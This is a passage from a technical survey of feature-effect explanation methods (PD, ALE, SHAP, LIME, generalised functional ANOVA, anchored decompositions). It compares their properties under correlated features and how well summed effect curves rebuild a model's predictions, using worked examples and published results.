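| Removal | Main effect only | Equal share of interactions | Interactions in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Marginal | −0.5 | −1.25 | −2 |
| Conditional | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The nine scores for the same feature, model and input range from −2.5 to 1.5. If the features were independent, all three rows would be 0, −1 and −2, so the differences between rows come from the correlation. For an additive model, the three columns would have equal values within the baseline row and within the marginal row.

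Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, focus on the marginal row and show that PD, SHAP and a version of permutation importance correspond to its three columns. If the three disagree at some input, the model must contain interactions. They can also agree at an input when the model contains interactions, since the interaction may be zero there. In the running example, all three give feature 1 a score of −0.5 at (1, −0.5).

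The toy model has five independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. It returns x0 when x1 is at least 0 and x2 otherwise. Because x1 only determines which of the two is returned, its PD curve is flat and its PD importance is zero. But its mean squared SHAP score is 1/24, or about 0.04, and its permutation importance is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Laberge and colleagues respond by explaining the model separately in different regions. Their FD-trees repeatedly split the data at the feature and threshold that most reduce a measure of non-additivity, such as the squared error left by the constant and main effects. In the toy example, the tree splits at x1 = 0.02, close to the true switch. Each side then has its own reference data, the model is almost exactly additive within each side, and the three methods nearly agree. Splitting also increased agreement for random forests and boosted trees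 on real data sets.

This approach suits a switch because one split removes the interaction. The product x1·x2 has an interaction in every region, however small. If the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, splitting the range of x1 in half cuts the interaction's variance within each region to a quarter of its original value. Making the interaction negligible may therefore take many regions, each with its own set of curves to read.

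*GRANITE* extends the idea to disagreements caused by correlation. Its example is

f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4,

where x1 is standard normal, x2 and x3 are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x4 is normal with mean x3 and variance 1. Only x3 and x4 depend on each other. Under marginal averages, the main effect of feature 1 is zero, while including its interactions in full gives 3·x1·x2. Splitting the data by x2 makes both 3·x1 in one region and −3·x1 in the other.

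Feature 4 has no interactions in f, but its marginal and conditional main effects still differ. The marginal effect is 2·x4, and the conditional effect is 2·x4 + E[X3 | X4 = x4]. At x4 = 1, these are 2 and about 2.76. Splitting by x3 removes the difference because x3 is then constant within each region.

The two sources of disagreement are partly connected, because conditional averages can turn correlation into interactions. *GRANITE* lists the same formula for the conditional main effect of feature 4 and for the version that includes its interactions in full. But the definition gives 2·x4 − 2·x3 for the second, since the average of X4 at a given x3 is x3. So the choice of how to count interactions matters even for this additive term when the averages are conditional.

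*GRANITE* proves that two methods with the same removal rule can differ only by weighted interactions of the worth function. If two methods treat interactions in the same way but one uses marginal averages and the other conditional averages, their difference depends on how far the two distributions diverge. These are the only two sources of disagreement partly by definition, since *GRANITE* counts only differences that come from the removal rule or the treatment of interactions. It does not compare an explanation of one prediction with a score for the whole data set, because they measure different things.

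## Which properties can hold together when features are correlated

When the features are independent, most of the decompositions described so far return the same components. P6 alone implies this for the methods that satisfy it. With two features, it requires f∅ + f1 to equal PD_1, f∅ + f2 to equal PD_2, and the sum of all four components to equal f. These equations have only one solution, and solving from small sets to large ones shows the same for any number of features. PD (after subtraction), ALE and the CE-based method therefore agree on the classical functional ANOVA. The conditional-expectation and generalised versions also reduce to it. For x1·x2 with independent features of mean zero, all of them return only the interaction x1·x2. Iwasawa and Matsumori add that results can still differ in practice because the methods estimate the components differently.

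These methods therefore disagree about dependent features. A better method can't fully resolve this disagreement, because some of the proposed properties contradict each other when features are correlated.

### Additive recovery against mutual orthogonality

Let f = x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Additive recovery requires the main effects to be x1 and x2, with no interaction. Their correlation is ρ, but mutual orthogonality requires it to be zero. So no method can have both properties when the features are correlated.

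The argument extends to every additive function g(x1) + h(x2). A method can have both properties for all of these functions only if every function of x1 is uncorrelated with every function of x2, which is equivalent to x1 and x2 being independent. Zero correlation between x1 and x2 isn't enough. For example, if x1 is standard normal and x2 is x1² plus independent noise, x1 and x2 are uncorrelated, but the main effects of x1² + x2 are correlated.

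At ρ = 0.5, the variance of x1 + x2 is 3. The two main effects have variance 1 each, and the remaining 1 is twice their covariance. Mutually orthogonal components have no covariance, so their variances alone must add up to 3. One way to achieve this is to rank the features. If x1 is ranked first, its main effect is everything it can predict, 1.5·x1. Then x2 has no main effect, and the remainder, x2 − 0.5·x1, becomes the interaction. These components are uncorrelated, with variances 2.25 and 0.75. But the model has no interaction and is symmetric in the two features, whereas this decomposition would swap their roles if x2 were ranked first.

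Treating the features equally doesn't help. By symmetry, both would get the same centred curve g, and for positive ρ we can write

X1 = √ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·E1 and X2 = √ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·E2,

where Z, E1 and E2 are independent standard normal variables. At a given Z, g(X1) and g(X2) are independent and have the same mean, m(Z). Their covariance is therefore the average of m(Z)², which is positive unless m is zero everywhere. For normal features, that happens only if g itself is zero. The only symmetric split with mutual orthogonality is thus the trivial one, which calls the whole of x1 + x2 an interaction.

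PD, ALE and generalised functional ANOVA all recover the components of an additive model, but their main effects can be correlated. Conditional expectations provide neither additive recovery nor uncorrelated main effects. They give main effects of 1.5·x1 and 1.5·x2 instead of x1 and x2, and the two incorrect effects still have a correlation of 0.5. The stacked orthogonality of Köhler and colleagues is compatible with additive recovery because it applies only between whole levels, so x1 and x2, which are both main effects, can be correlated.

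Operational orthogonality (P5) doesn't conflict with additive recovery either, because it concerns a second pass of the method and not correlations. Apley calls the ALE version of this property orthogonality-like and says he has not found an inner product that would make it true orthogonality. One does exist for any method that satisfies P3 to P5:

⟨f, g⟩ = Σ E[H_J(f)·H_J(g)], summed over every set J.

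If f and g are components for two different sets, then for each J at least one of H_J(f) and H_J(g) is zero, so the sum is zero. If ⟨f, f⟩ = 0, then every component of f is zero, so f is zero. But this inner product doesn't split the variance of f. For ALE in the running example at ρ = 0.5, the squared lengths of the main effects and the interaction add up to 0.8125, while the variance of f is 1.25.

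### The running example in one table

For f = x1·x2, all the methods in the next table return a decomposition of the form

ρ + c·(x1² − 1) + c·(x2² − 1) + interaction,

and they differ only in the coefficient c. The numbers in the last four columns are for ρ = 0.5.

| Method | c | c at ρ = 0.5 | Interaction at (2, 2) | Average interaction at a given x1 | Correlation of interaction with x1² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
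| PD, naive or proper | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5·(x1² − 1) | 0.63 |
| ALE | ρ/2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1875·(x1² − 1) | 0.35 |
| Generalised functional ANOVA | ρ/(1 + ρ²) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional expectations | ρ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125·(x1² − 1) | −0.25 |

The six requirements rule out only the last row. In fact, they allow every possible value of c. The construction theorem starts from rough operators L_J, and its conditions still hold if we blend two sets of them:

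L_J = (1 − t)·(PD version) + t·(ALE version).

The resulting method satisfies P1 to P6 for any number t, and its coefficient is t·ρ/2. So if ρ isn't zero, we can choose t to give x1 a U-shaped or upside-down U-shaped effect, as steep as we like, and still meet all six requirements.

Applying any of the first three methods in the table to another's interaction also gives a nonzero main effect. All three are linear and recover additive functions, so this main effect equals the difference between their coefficients. Applying ALE to PD's interaction gives 0.25·(x1² − 1), and applying PD to ALE's gives the negative of that.

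Hierarchical orthogonality does determine c. The average interaction at a given x1 is

[ρ − c·(1 + ρ²)]·(x1² − 1),

which is zero for every x1 only if c = ρ/(1 + ρ²).

With ALE, c = ρ/2 and the average is (ρ/2)·(1 − ρ²)·(x1² − 1), so ALE's interaction remains correlated with functions of x1 alone. Its covariance with x1² is ρ·(1 − ρ²), its standard deviation is 1 − ρ², and the standard deviation of x1² is √2. The correlation is therefore ρ/√2, or 0.35 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.64 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.5, a fifth of the variance of ALE's interaction comes from separate curves in x1 and x2, which could be moved into the main effects by adding 0.15·(x² − 1) to each.

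A best fit can't leave a correlation like this behind. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) proves it by contradiction. Suppose the remainder r of a least-squares fit has a positive average product b with some function h that the fit could have used. Subtracting λ·h from the remainder changes the mean squared error by

λ²·E[h²] − 2·λ·b,

which is negative for any positive λ below 2b/E[h²], so the fit was not the best one. With ALE's interaction as r and x1² − 1 as h, b is 0.375 and E[h²] is 2. Adding 0.1875·(x1² − 1) to the main effect of x1 would lower the error of the two curves from 0.5625 to about 0.492.

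Correlated components don't make ALE's decomposition invalid. Apley argues that for plotting a model's effects, uncorrelated components may be less useful than components that stay the same when the decomposition is applied to them again. But anyone who wants an interaction plot to exclude everything that a single-feature curve could show will still find part of such a curve in ALE's plot.

### The dispute over generalised functional ANOVA

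Iwasawa and Matsumori say that generalised functional ANOVA does not meet both P1 to P6 and hierarchical orthogonality, because it does not guarantee additive recovery, even for f = x1 + x2. If it met them all, it would be possible to have both kinds of purity.

They calculate a main effect of 2·x1 using the conditional-expectation decomposition, and the result is correct for that method. They do not formally define the generalised version or work out its components. They cite section 5.6 of the 2020 version of the ALE paper for the generalised version's failure.

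In the 2016 version, Apley objects to "any functional ANOVA decomposition that gives uncorrelated main effects". The objection, that additive recovery conflicts with mutual orthogonality, is sound. But the same discussion describes Hooker's components as uncorrelated only when one feature set contains the other. Hooker's main effects of x1 and x2 can therefore be correlated, so the objection does not apply to them.

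A direct check gives the same answer. Hooker's constraint requires only that a main effect average zero, because the only strict subset of {1} or {2} is the empty set. Once centred, x1 and x2 therefore satisfy the constraint with no interaction term. If the solution is unique, they are the components, whatever the correlation.

The disagreement could come from the choice of weights, which the sources describe differently. Iwasawa and Matsumori say the method starts from uniformly distributed features and adds weights, for use when the true distribution is unknown. Apley says that Hooker weights by the joint density of the data, and Ferrere and colleagues write the problem the same way. Lengerich and colleagues allow any density as the weight.

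The weights don't affect additive recovery up to constants, because the check above works with any weights, but they do affect P1 and P6. Suppose both features lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.3 in the data. With uniform weights, the main effect of x1 in x1 + x2 is x1 − 0.5, which averages −0.2 over the data and so violates P1. If the features are also independent, P6 requires the main effect of x1 in x1·x2 to have slope 0.3, but uniform weights give it slope 0.5. The uniformly weighted version is therefore not an ID, though for a different reason from the one Iwasawa and Matsumori give.

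Uniqueness is a better explanation. If X2 is an exact copy of X1, generalised functional ANOVA allows both x1 + x2 and 2·x1 + 0, while PD and ALE still return x1 and x2. Iwasawa and Matsumori are right that the method doesn't guarantee recovery in this case, which their six requirements include because they don't restrict how features depend on each other. In their own example, however, the two features have a correlation of about 0.71, so the solution is unique.

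Estimation can also leave a small part of a model unexplained. Neural additive models are sums of one-feature networks, so their exact main effects reproduce them completely. When Ferrere and colleagues estimated the main effects of three such models, the estimates explained 94% of the variance of the California house price model and 100%, to two decimals, for the other two. The missing 6% comes from truncating the series and estimating the densities, not from how the components are defined.

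### Checking the six requirements

Suppose the weights are the data density and the solution is unique for every function with finite variance. Then any set of components that adds up to f and satisfies the hierarchical constraints must be the decomposition, so we can check the requirements by proposing a set and verifying that it meets these two conditions.

The method is linear because adding the corresponding components of two functions gives components that still satisfy the constraints and add up to the sum of the functions. P1 holds because the constraints make every component except the constant orthogonal to constants. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* also states that these components have zero means.

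For P3, suppose g depends only on the features in J. Then g has a generalised decomposition over those features alone. The constraint on each component involves only the joint distribution of that component's features, so it doesn't change when other features are added. The components for J and its subsets, with zero for every other set, still satisfy all the constraints and add up to g, so they are the full decomposition.

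P2 follows from this. If g has no joint part in J, it is a sum of functions that each leave out some feature of J. None of these functions has a component for J, so g has none either, by linearity.

P4 and P5 hold because assigning f_J to the set J and zero to every other set satisfies the constraints and adds up to f_J, so decomposing the component f_J again returns that assignment. P6 holds because, when features are independent, the method reduces to the classical formula. The components for J and its subsets then add up to E[f | x_J], which equals PD_J.

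Ferrere and colleagues do not discuss the six requirements, but their building blocks lead to the same conclusions. P4 and P5 follow because each function has only one expansion in the blocks, and P3 follows because functions of the features in T can be expanded using only the blocks for T and its subsets. Their analytical example, which has three correlated features and a function that does not depend on x3, also illustrates P2. The exact main effect of x3 is zero, and the curve that TreeHFD estimated for it from a tree ensemble was close to zero.

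Generalised functional ANOVA is an ID whenever its solution is unique and its weights match the data. It is also the only ID with hierarchical orthogonality, because any exact sum that satisfies the orthogonality constraints must be that unique solution.

Hierarchical orthogonality also rules out what Apley calls multiplicative unbiasedness, which means recovering the shape of a factor in a product even when the features are correlated. PD has this property. For x1·x2, it requires the main effect of x1 to be a multiple of x1, possibly zero. Hierarchical orthogonality requires that main effect to be 0.4·(x1² − 1) at ρ = 0.5, so no method can have both properties. Apley considers it unclear whether multiplicative unbiasedness is desirable when the two features depend on each other. ALE guarantees it only when they are independent.

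He also objects to the generalised method on practical grounds. It requires estimating the joint density, which is difficult with many features, and in Hooker's formulation it solves for all the components at once. ALE needs no density estimate and can stop after the main effects. These are good reasons to choose ALE in some applications, but they don't affect whether the generalised method recovers x1 + x2.

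### Methods against properties

In the table below, "yes" means the property holds for correlated features in general, and "no" means it fails for at least some functions and distributions. P6 refers to independent features by definition. An asterisk marks an entry derived from the definitions, and the others are published results or part of a method's published definition. Mutual orthogonality has no column because all eight methods fail it.

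| Method | Own features only | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Additive recovery | Hierarchical orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PD functions | Yes | No* | No* | No* | Yes* | No* | No* | Curves only* | No* |
| Naive PD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No* |
| Proper PD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* |
| ALE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* |
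| Conditional expectations | Yes | Yes* | No* | Yes* | No* | No* | Yes | No | No* |
| Generalised functional ANOVA | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | Yes*, disputed | Yes |
| Fitted components of order m | Yes | Yes* | No* | No* | Yes* | Yes* | No* | Yes* | Up to order m |
| SHAP scores | No | – | – | – | – | – | – | Marginal only | – |

The ALE row applies when f is smooth, or when ALE is defined through differences so that it also covers jumps. The generalised row applies when the weights come from the data and the solution is unique.

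The first row uses PD_J as the component for J. This choice fails almost every property, because the two-feature PD function of x1 + x2 is x1 + x2 again, so adding the two one-feature curves to it counts each effect twice. P4 holds because averaging over features that a function doesn't use leaves the function unchanged. Iwasawa and Matsumori point out that one- and two-feature PD functions were never meant to be the terms of a sum, so these failures don't count against PD plots. Naive PD subtracts the lower-order terms and fails only P4 and P5, on functions such as the three-feature product that produced −x3.

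Conditional expectations satisfy P3 because the components for J and its subsets add up to E[f | x_J], which equals f if f depends only on the features in J. But the method can also give features outside J effects that cancel each other, as it did with bathrooms in the model that used only size, so it fails P2. Decomposing the interaction in the running example a second time gives a main effect of −0.125·(x1² − 1), so P4 and P5 fail too.

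The row for fitted components describes MID when its solution is unique and m is smaller than d − 1. MID puts everything above order m into the top component. With three independent features and m = 1, for example, the whole of x1·x2 goes into the three-feature component. This breaks P2, because f has no joint part in all three features, and P6, because the pair {1, 2} gets nothing. The top component is correlated with x1·x2, a function of only two of its features, so hierarchical orthogonality holds only up to order m. If m equals d − 1, the proof in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* applies to every function that leaves out at least one feature. The fit then gives the same components as generalised functional ANOVA, which is why both have a coefficient of 0.4 in the running example.

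The SHAP row has dashes because P1 to P6 concern functions of a fixed feature set, and SHAP scores aren't such functions. SHAP satisfies a weaker condition that Gevaert and Saeys call feature-level consistency. Under this condition, a feature's score at a given input is zero if removing the feature never changes the output there, whichever other features are already missing.

They illustrate the idea with f = max(x1, x2), where removing a feature means setting it to 0. At the input (0, 2), removing x1 never changes the output, so its Shapley score is 0. At (1, 2), removing x1 changes the output only if x2 has already been removed, and the score is 0.5. At (1, 0.5), the score is 0.75, although x1 is still 1.

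SHAP variants define feature removal differently, so conditional SHAP can meet this definition of consistency and still give a nonzero score to a feature that f ignores.

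## How well the effects rebuild the model's predictions

The properties in the last table don't tell us how much of a model survives in its one-feature curves. To find out, we can add the curves up and compare the sum with the model's predictions on realistic inputs:

R² = 1 − E[(f − sum)²] / Var(f).

The sum includes a constant that makes its average equal the average prediction. An R² of 1 means the curves reproduce the model's predictions. At 0 they do no better than always giving the average prediction, and below 0 they do worse.

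Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, use 1 − R² for the ALE main effects as a measure of a model's interaction strength. Their aim was to compare models. On a data set about abalone, a random forest and a support vector machine had the same prediction error, but their interaction strengths were 0.30 and 0.12, so the ALE curves describe the second model better. Among models of wine quality, the most accurate had an interaction strength of 0.64 and a mean absolute error of 0.41. Keeping the strength at 0.2 or below raised the lowest error to 0.52. (The same idea with PD curves is older. Laberge and colleagues credit it to a 2004 paper by Hooker and call the squared error the "L2 cost of exclusion".)

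In the running example, f = x1·x2, this interaction strength is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²). It falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to 0.45 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.9, although the model does not change. The strength therefore depends on both the model and how well curves in the correlated features can approximate the interaction.

### Scores for three simple functions

For x1·x2, the methods compared earlier all give main effects of the form c·(x1² − 1) and c·(x2² − 1). Each curve has variance 2c² and covariance 2ρc with f, and the covariance between the two curves is 2ρ²c². Putting these into the formula for R² gives

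R² = 8ρc/(1 + ρ²) − 4c²,

which is 3.2c − 4c² at ρ = 0.5. The table shows the scores for the values of c found earlier, along with those for two other functions of the same features.

| Curves | x1 + x2 | x1·x2 | (x1 − x2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| ALE | 1 | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| Conditional expectations | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Generalised functional ANOVA | 1 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

No pair of curves can rebuild the predictions more accurately than the pair in the last row. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* that a sum of two curves is the best additive fit if and only if the remainder averages zero at every value of each feature. With two features, generalised functional ANOVA puts this same constraint on the interaction.

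The ranking of the other methods depends on the function. Conditional expectations score higher than ALE on the product but lower on x1 + x2, where they count shared information twice. The double counting gets worse with more features. If f is the sum of five features with pairwise correlation 0.5, each conditional-expectation curve is three times too steep and the score is −3.

PD does badly on (x1 − x2)² because it averages away the term −2·x1·x2, leaving the curves x1² − 1 and x2² − 1. In the model, that term cancels much of the two squares when the features have similar values, as they usually do.

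König and colleagues also give an example of two models that the score distinguishes but a more common comparison does not. The first model is x1 + x2 with independent features. The second is x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.5 between the features. In both, each feature alone can predict half of the variance and the two together predict all of it, so comparing those shares doesn't reveal a difference. But the best pair of curves rebuilds all of the first model and only 74% of the second.

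### Turning an explanation into a predictor

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) use the score to compare explanation methods. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to predict the model's output from it.

Each explanation is computed on three quarters of the data and scored on the rest. For PD and ALE, the prediction for a data point is the sum of the centred curves' values at that point's feature values, plus a constant. Only the constant is fitted, so a good score can't come from a flexible model making up for a bad explanation.

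SHAP and LIME return scores for individual inputs, so Selbæk and Hammer first have to turn these scores into curves. For each feature, they sort the inputs into 20 bins by the feature's value, average its scores in each bin and join the averages with straight lines. In their version of LIME, a weighted linear model approximates f around each input, and a feature's score is its slope in that model times the distance of its value from the feature's mean.

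In the running example, averaging the marginal SHAP scores at each x1 gives the ALE main effect, so SHAP also gets 0.55. If LIME's linear models are local enough, their slope in x1 is x2, so the LIME score for x1 is x1·x2. Averaging these scores at each x1 gives the curve 0.5·(x1² − 1), and LIME then gets 0.60, the same as conditional expectations.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) builds the same SHAP curves and bounds the error of their sum. SHAP scores add up exactly to the prediction, so the sum of the curves can differ from the prediction only where the scores deviate from their curves. With d features, the mean squared error is at most d²·ε, where ε limits how much each score varies with the other features. In the running example, each score has a mean squared deviation of 0.1875 from its curve. Using this value as ε gives a bound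 of 0.75, compared with an actual error of 0.5625.

Selbæk and Hammer warn against a more obvious way to turn SHAP into a predictor, averaging the total scores of nearby training inputs. Each input's scores always add up to the model's prediction for that input minus the average prediction, so invented scores with the same totals would give the same result.

### The additive projection theorem

When the features are independent, the sum of the PD curves is the best additive summary of the model. To prove it, let c_j be the centred PD curve of feature j, let s = f∅ + Σ c_j be the sum of the curves and the constant, and let r = f − s be the remainder. With independent features, PD_j(x_j) is also the average prediction among inputs with that value of x_j, so

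E[r | x_j] = PD_j(x_j) − f∅ − c_j(x_j) − Σ E[c_k(X_k)] = 0,

where the last sum runs over the other features. The first three terms cancel by the definition of c_j. The rest are zero because each c_k averages zero and x_j carries no information about X_k. Since r averages zero at every value of every feature, it is uncorrelated with all one-feature functions. For any other sum of curves a, the error is therefore

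E[(f − a)²] = E[r²] + E[(s − a)²],

which is smallest when a = s.

Selbæk and Hammer say this result was already known and claim only its consequences as new. *Additive models in high dimensions* proves a more general version, for sums of functions that each depend on up to m features.

Experimenters can sometimes guarantee independence by design. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) applies the same measure to sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into many features. The experiment keeps or drops each feature independently of the others, so interactions account for exactly the share of the behaviour's variance that the best sum of one-feature effects can't explain.

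### Refitting as a sign of dependence

We can multiply each PD curve by its own coefficient before adding them up, and choose the coefficients by least squares. If the features are independent, this can't help, because by the theorem the best coefficients are all 1. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that if refitting does improve the score on new data, the features are probably dependent. This check needs only one extra regression and no estimate of the features' joint distribution.

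Selbæk and Hammer tested refitting on synthetic data with eight normally distributed features whose correlation they could set. At zero correlation, refitting changed the score by at most 0.4% for boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, however strong the interactions were. At a correlation of 0.3 the gains were about 1% to 2%, and at 0.6 they were 4% to 18%. At 0.85, refitting raised the score by 59% for the neural network and by 4% for the random forest. They suspect, but did not test, that the smooth models extrapolate wildly at the unrealistic inputs PD uses, while trees can't predict outside the range of their leaf values.

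Random forests also need a different baseline, since refitting lowered their scores by 1.5% to 4.1% even when the features were independent.

The check can miss dependence altogether. If the model is additive, the PD curves already reproduce it, so refitting gains nothing at any correlation. The problem is more serious in the running example, where the PD curves are flat. No coefficient can give a flat curve a shape, so the gain is zero at ρ = 0.5. Someone who took the zero gain as a sign of independence would conclude that no additive description can explain any of the model, although the best one explains 64%. The check does detect dependence for (x1 − x2)², where refitting shrinks both curves to a fifth of their height and raises the score from −1.5 to 0.10.

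### The results on real data

In the main study, Selbæk and Hammer trained four kinds of model (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on each of 13 real and 9 synthetic data sets, and repeated the split into training and test data 20 times. They report 2,000 combinations of data set, model and split, which corresponds to 25 data sets instead of 22, probably because the count includes three that they excluded.

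The control shuffles the values along each curve, which keeps the size of the effects but destroys the link between a feature's value and its effect. The table gives average R² on the real data.

| Curves | Added up as they are | With refitted coefficients | With shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

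Replacing the curves with random noise of the same size gave similar negative scores, so the test responds to the content of an explanation. Shuffling the curves lowers LIME's score less than the other methods' scores because LIME's curves are too flat. A penalty in its linear models shrinks their slopes, which is also why refitting helps LIME so much.

SHAP scored higher than PD on 12 of the 13 real data sets, while the difference between PD and ALE was too small to rank one above the other. On all five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scored slightly below PD, by 0.005 on average, as the theorem predicts.

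If the features were independent, the PD score would also be an upper bound for every other additive explanation. On the real data, 48% of the results for the other methods exceeded it, so Selbæk and Hammer treat it as an upper bound only under independence. They also left out one real data set where PD failed badly for a support vector machine, and acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure they warn about on theoretical grounds.

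They estimate that leaving the coefficients at 1 lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real data. Their table suggests a larger loss for PD, since refitting the coefficients raised its average score from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. Refitting also reduced SHAP's lead over PD from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of that lead came from the scale of the curves rather than their shape.

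The rebuilt predictors also did well on the original task. For the classification data sets, Selbæk and Hammer measured how reliably each predictor ranked positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original models averaged 0.917 and the summed SHAP curves 0.895. An additive model trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.900.

Some other measures of explanation quality failed a much easier test. Selbæk and Hammer damaged the curves by known amounts and checked whether each measure gave the originals a better score. R² did so in 96.7% of comparisons, close to the 98.0% of the best established measure. Infidelity, which measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of small changes to the input, gave the originals a better score than shuffled versions only 35% of the time.

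### What a high score can hide

A curve can score well by relying on correlations between features. ALE scores higher than PD on the running example because its curve reflects the tendency of x2 to be high when x1 is high. This makes ALE better for predicting the model's output on similar data, but the higher score doesn't show that its curve describes the model's use of x1 more accurately.

SHAP's R² has the same source in this example. Selbæk and Hammer attribute SHAP's lead to the SHAP values themselves, not to the step that averages them into curves. As evidence, they binned the model's own predictions in the same way, without using any explanation method, and got an R² of 0.781 after refitting, lower than PD, ALE and SHAP. Binning alone therefore can't produce SHAP's result, but it may still contribute to it. In the running example, SHAP's R² comes entirely from binning. If we average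 the same SHAP values over all values of x2, instead of those that occur with a given x1, the curve is flat and R² falls from 0.55 to 0.

Because of this borrowing, a method can even score higher by including a feature that the model doesn't use. In the earlier example, where x3 is a noisy copy of x1·x2, a curve in x3 raises the score, while PD, ALE and generalised functional ANOVA all score 0 because they leave x3 out.

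Including all the interactions wouldn't solve the problem, because every exact decomposition would then score 1. The score for one-feature curves measures how much of the model a method has placed in them, but not whether it belongs there. The score is still useful to know before relying on the curves.

### Drawing what the curves leave out

A low score means the curves miss something, but it doesn't identify what. *SAILS* looks for the missing part in the local changes that ALE averages. Within a narrow bin of x1, those changes vary only because of features that interact with x1. The method fits an additive model to the changes in each bin, using the other features as inputs. The fitted curves show how each of these features alters the effect of x1.

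*SAILS* classes an interaction as linear in x1 if a single curve fits the results from all bins, for example with an R² of at least 0.9. Correlation between the features can make x1·x2 fail this test, even though it is exactly linear in x1. Its local change per unit of x1 is x2, and after centring, the fitted curve in the bin at x1 = z is x2 − ρz. This is a straight line with slope 1 in every bin, but correlation shifts it from bin to bin. With equally filled bins, the R² of the single curve is 1 − ρ², which at ρ = 0.5 is 0.75, below the 0.9 threshold.

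In simulations with nine features, the method detected interactions more reliably than it classified them. It correctly found no interaction for an unused feature whose correlation with x1 was about 0.85. For another feature with the same correlation, it couldn't test whether the interaction was a product of two one-feature functions, because no value of that feature occurred in every bin of x1. Interactions of three or more features also distorted the plots, because the additive model in each bin can't represent them.

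The real application is a boosted tree model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. The fitted curves explained 96% of the variation in the local effects of solar radiation, on average across the bins. They show that low radiation raises predicted consumption during the day, when overcast skies make people switch on lights. In hot weather, high radiation also raises it, plausibly because of air conditioning. These patterns make sense, but we can't check them against the true components, which are unknown for a real model.

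## The choice of reference distribution

A flat effect curve means that changing a feature leaves the prediction unchanged on average. That average depends on the values the other features take, so a feature can have no effect with one choice of values and a strong effect with another. For example, raising x1 by one unit in f = (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) changes f by x2 − 1, so f falls by 1 when x2 is held at 0, doesn't change when x2 is held at 1, and rises by 2 when x2 is held at 3.

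Measured from the baseline (0, 0), the function splits into

1 − x1 − x2 + x1·x2,

so both features have a downward-sloping main effect. Measured from (1, 1), the constant is 0, both main effects vanish and the interaction is the whole function. Both sums are exact. A distribution can take the place of the baseline, and the main effect of x1 then depends on the distribution:

| Reference | Main effect of x1 |
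|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | −x1 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 0 |
| Uniform, both features from 0 to 1 | −0.5·(x1 − 0.5) |
| Uniform, both features from 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Product of marginals, standard normal features | −x1 |
| Joint distribution, same features with ρ = 0.5 (generalised functional ANOVA) | −x1 + 0.4·(x1² − 1) |

Common explanation methods differ in the same way. Besides the two versions of SHAP, Gevaert and Saeys list an older Shapley method from 2010 and occlusion. The 2010 method draws values from a uniform distribution. Occlusion covers image patches with a fixed colour, so it uses a single baseline. If it covers only one patch and that patch already has the baseline colour, the patch gets a score of zero, whatever it depicts.

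In Gevaert and Saeys's example of max(x1, x2) at the input (0, 2), x1 has no influence with a baseline of 0. It also has none with a baseline of 1, because max(1, 2) is still 2, although they mistakenly say that it does. A baseline of 3 gives x1 influence by changing the result to 3.

### Measuring from a single baseline

The split from a fixed baseline c is called the anchored decomposition, and *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces it back at least to work by Ilya Sobol' in 1969. For two features, its components are

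f∅ = f(c1, c2)

f1(x1) = f(x1, c2) − f(c1, c2)

f12(x1, x2) = f(x1, x2) − f(x1, c2) − f(c1, x2) + f(c1, c2),

and f2 follows the same pattern as f1. Every component except the constant is zero whenever one of its features is at its baseline value. Rieger and Wendland (2024), in *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension*, call this the annihilation property and state that only one decomposition has it. With two features the reason is easy to see. Setting x2 to c2 removes f2 and f12 from the sum, so f(x1, c2) must equal f∅ + f1(x1).

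The anchored decomposition is one of the splits that Kuo and colleagues proved minimal. It recovers additive models however correlated the features are, because it doesn't use the data distribution. It also takes little compute, since evaluating a two-feature interaction at one point takes four predictions, while PD needs predictions for every row of background data.

*ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) describes the anchored decomposition as functional ANOVA with all the weight on one point. The full sum is exact for any anchor, but if the higher-order terms are dropped, its accuracy depends on the anchor. The paper cites recommendations to use either an input whose output is close to the average output or the average input, and it uses the average input in its own experiments.

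The two can differ considerably. In the running example, f = x1·x2 with ρ = 0.5, dropping the anchored interaction leaves a mean squared error of

1.5 + (c1 + c2)² + c1²·c2².

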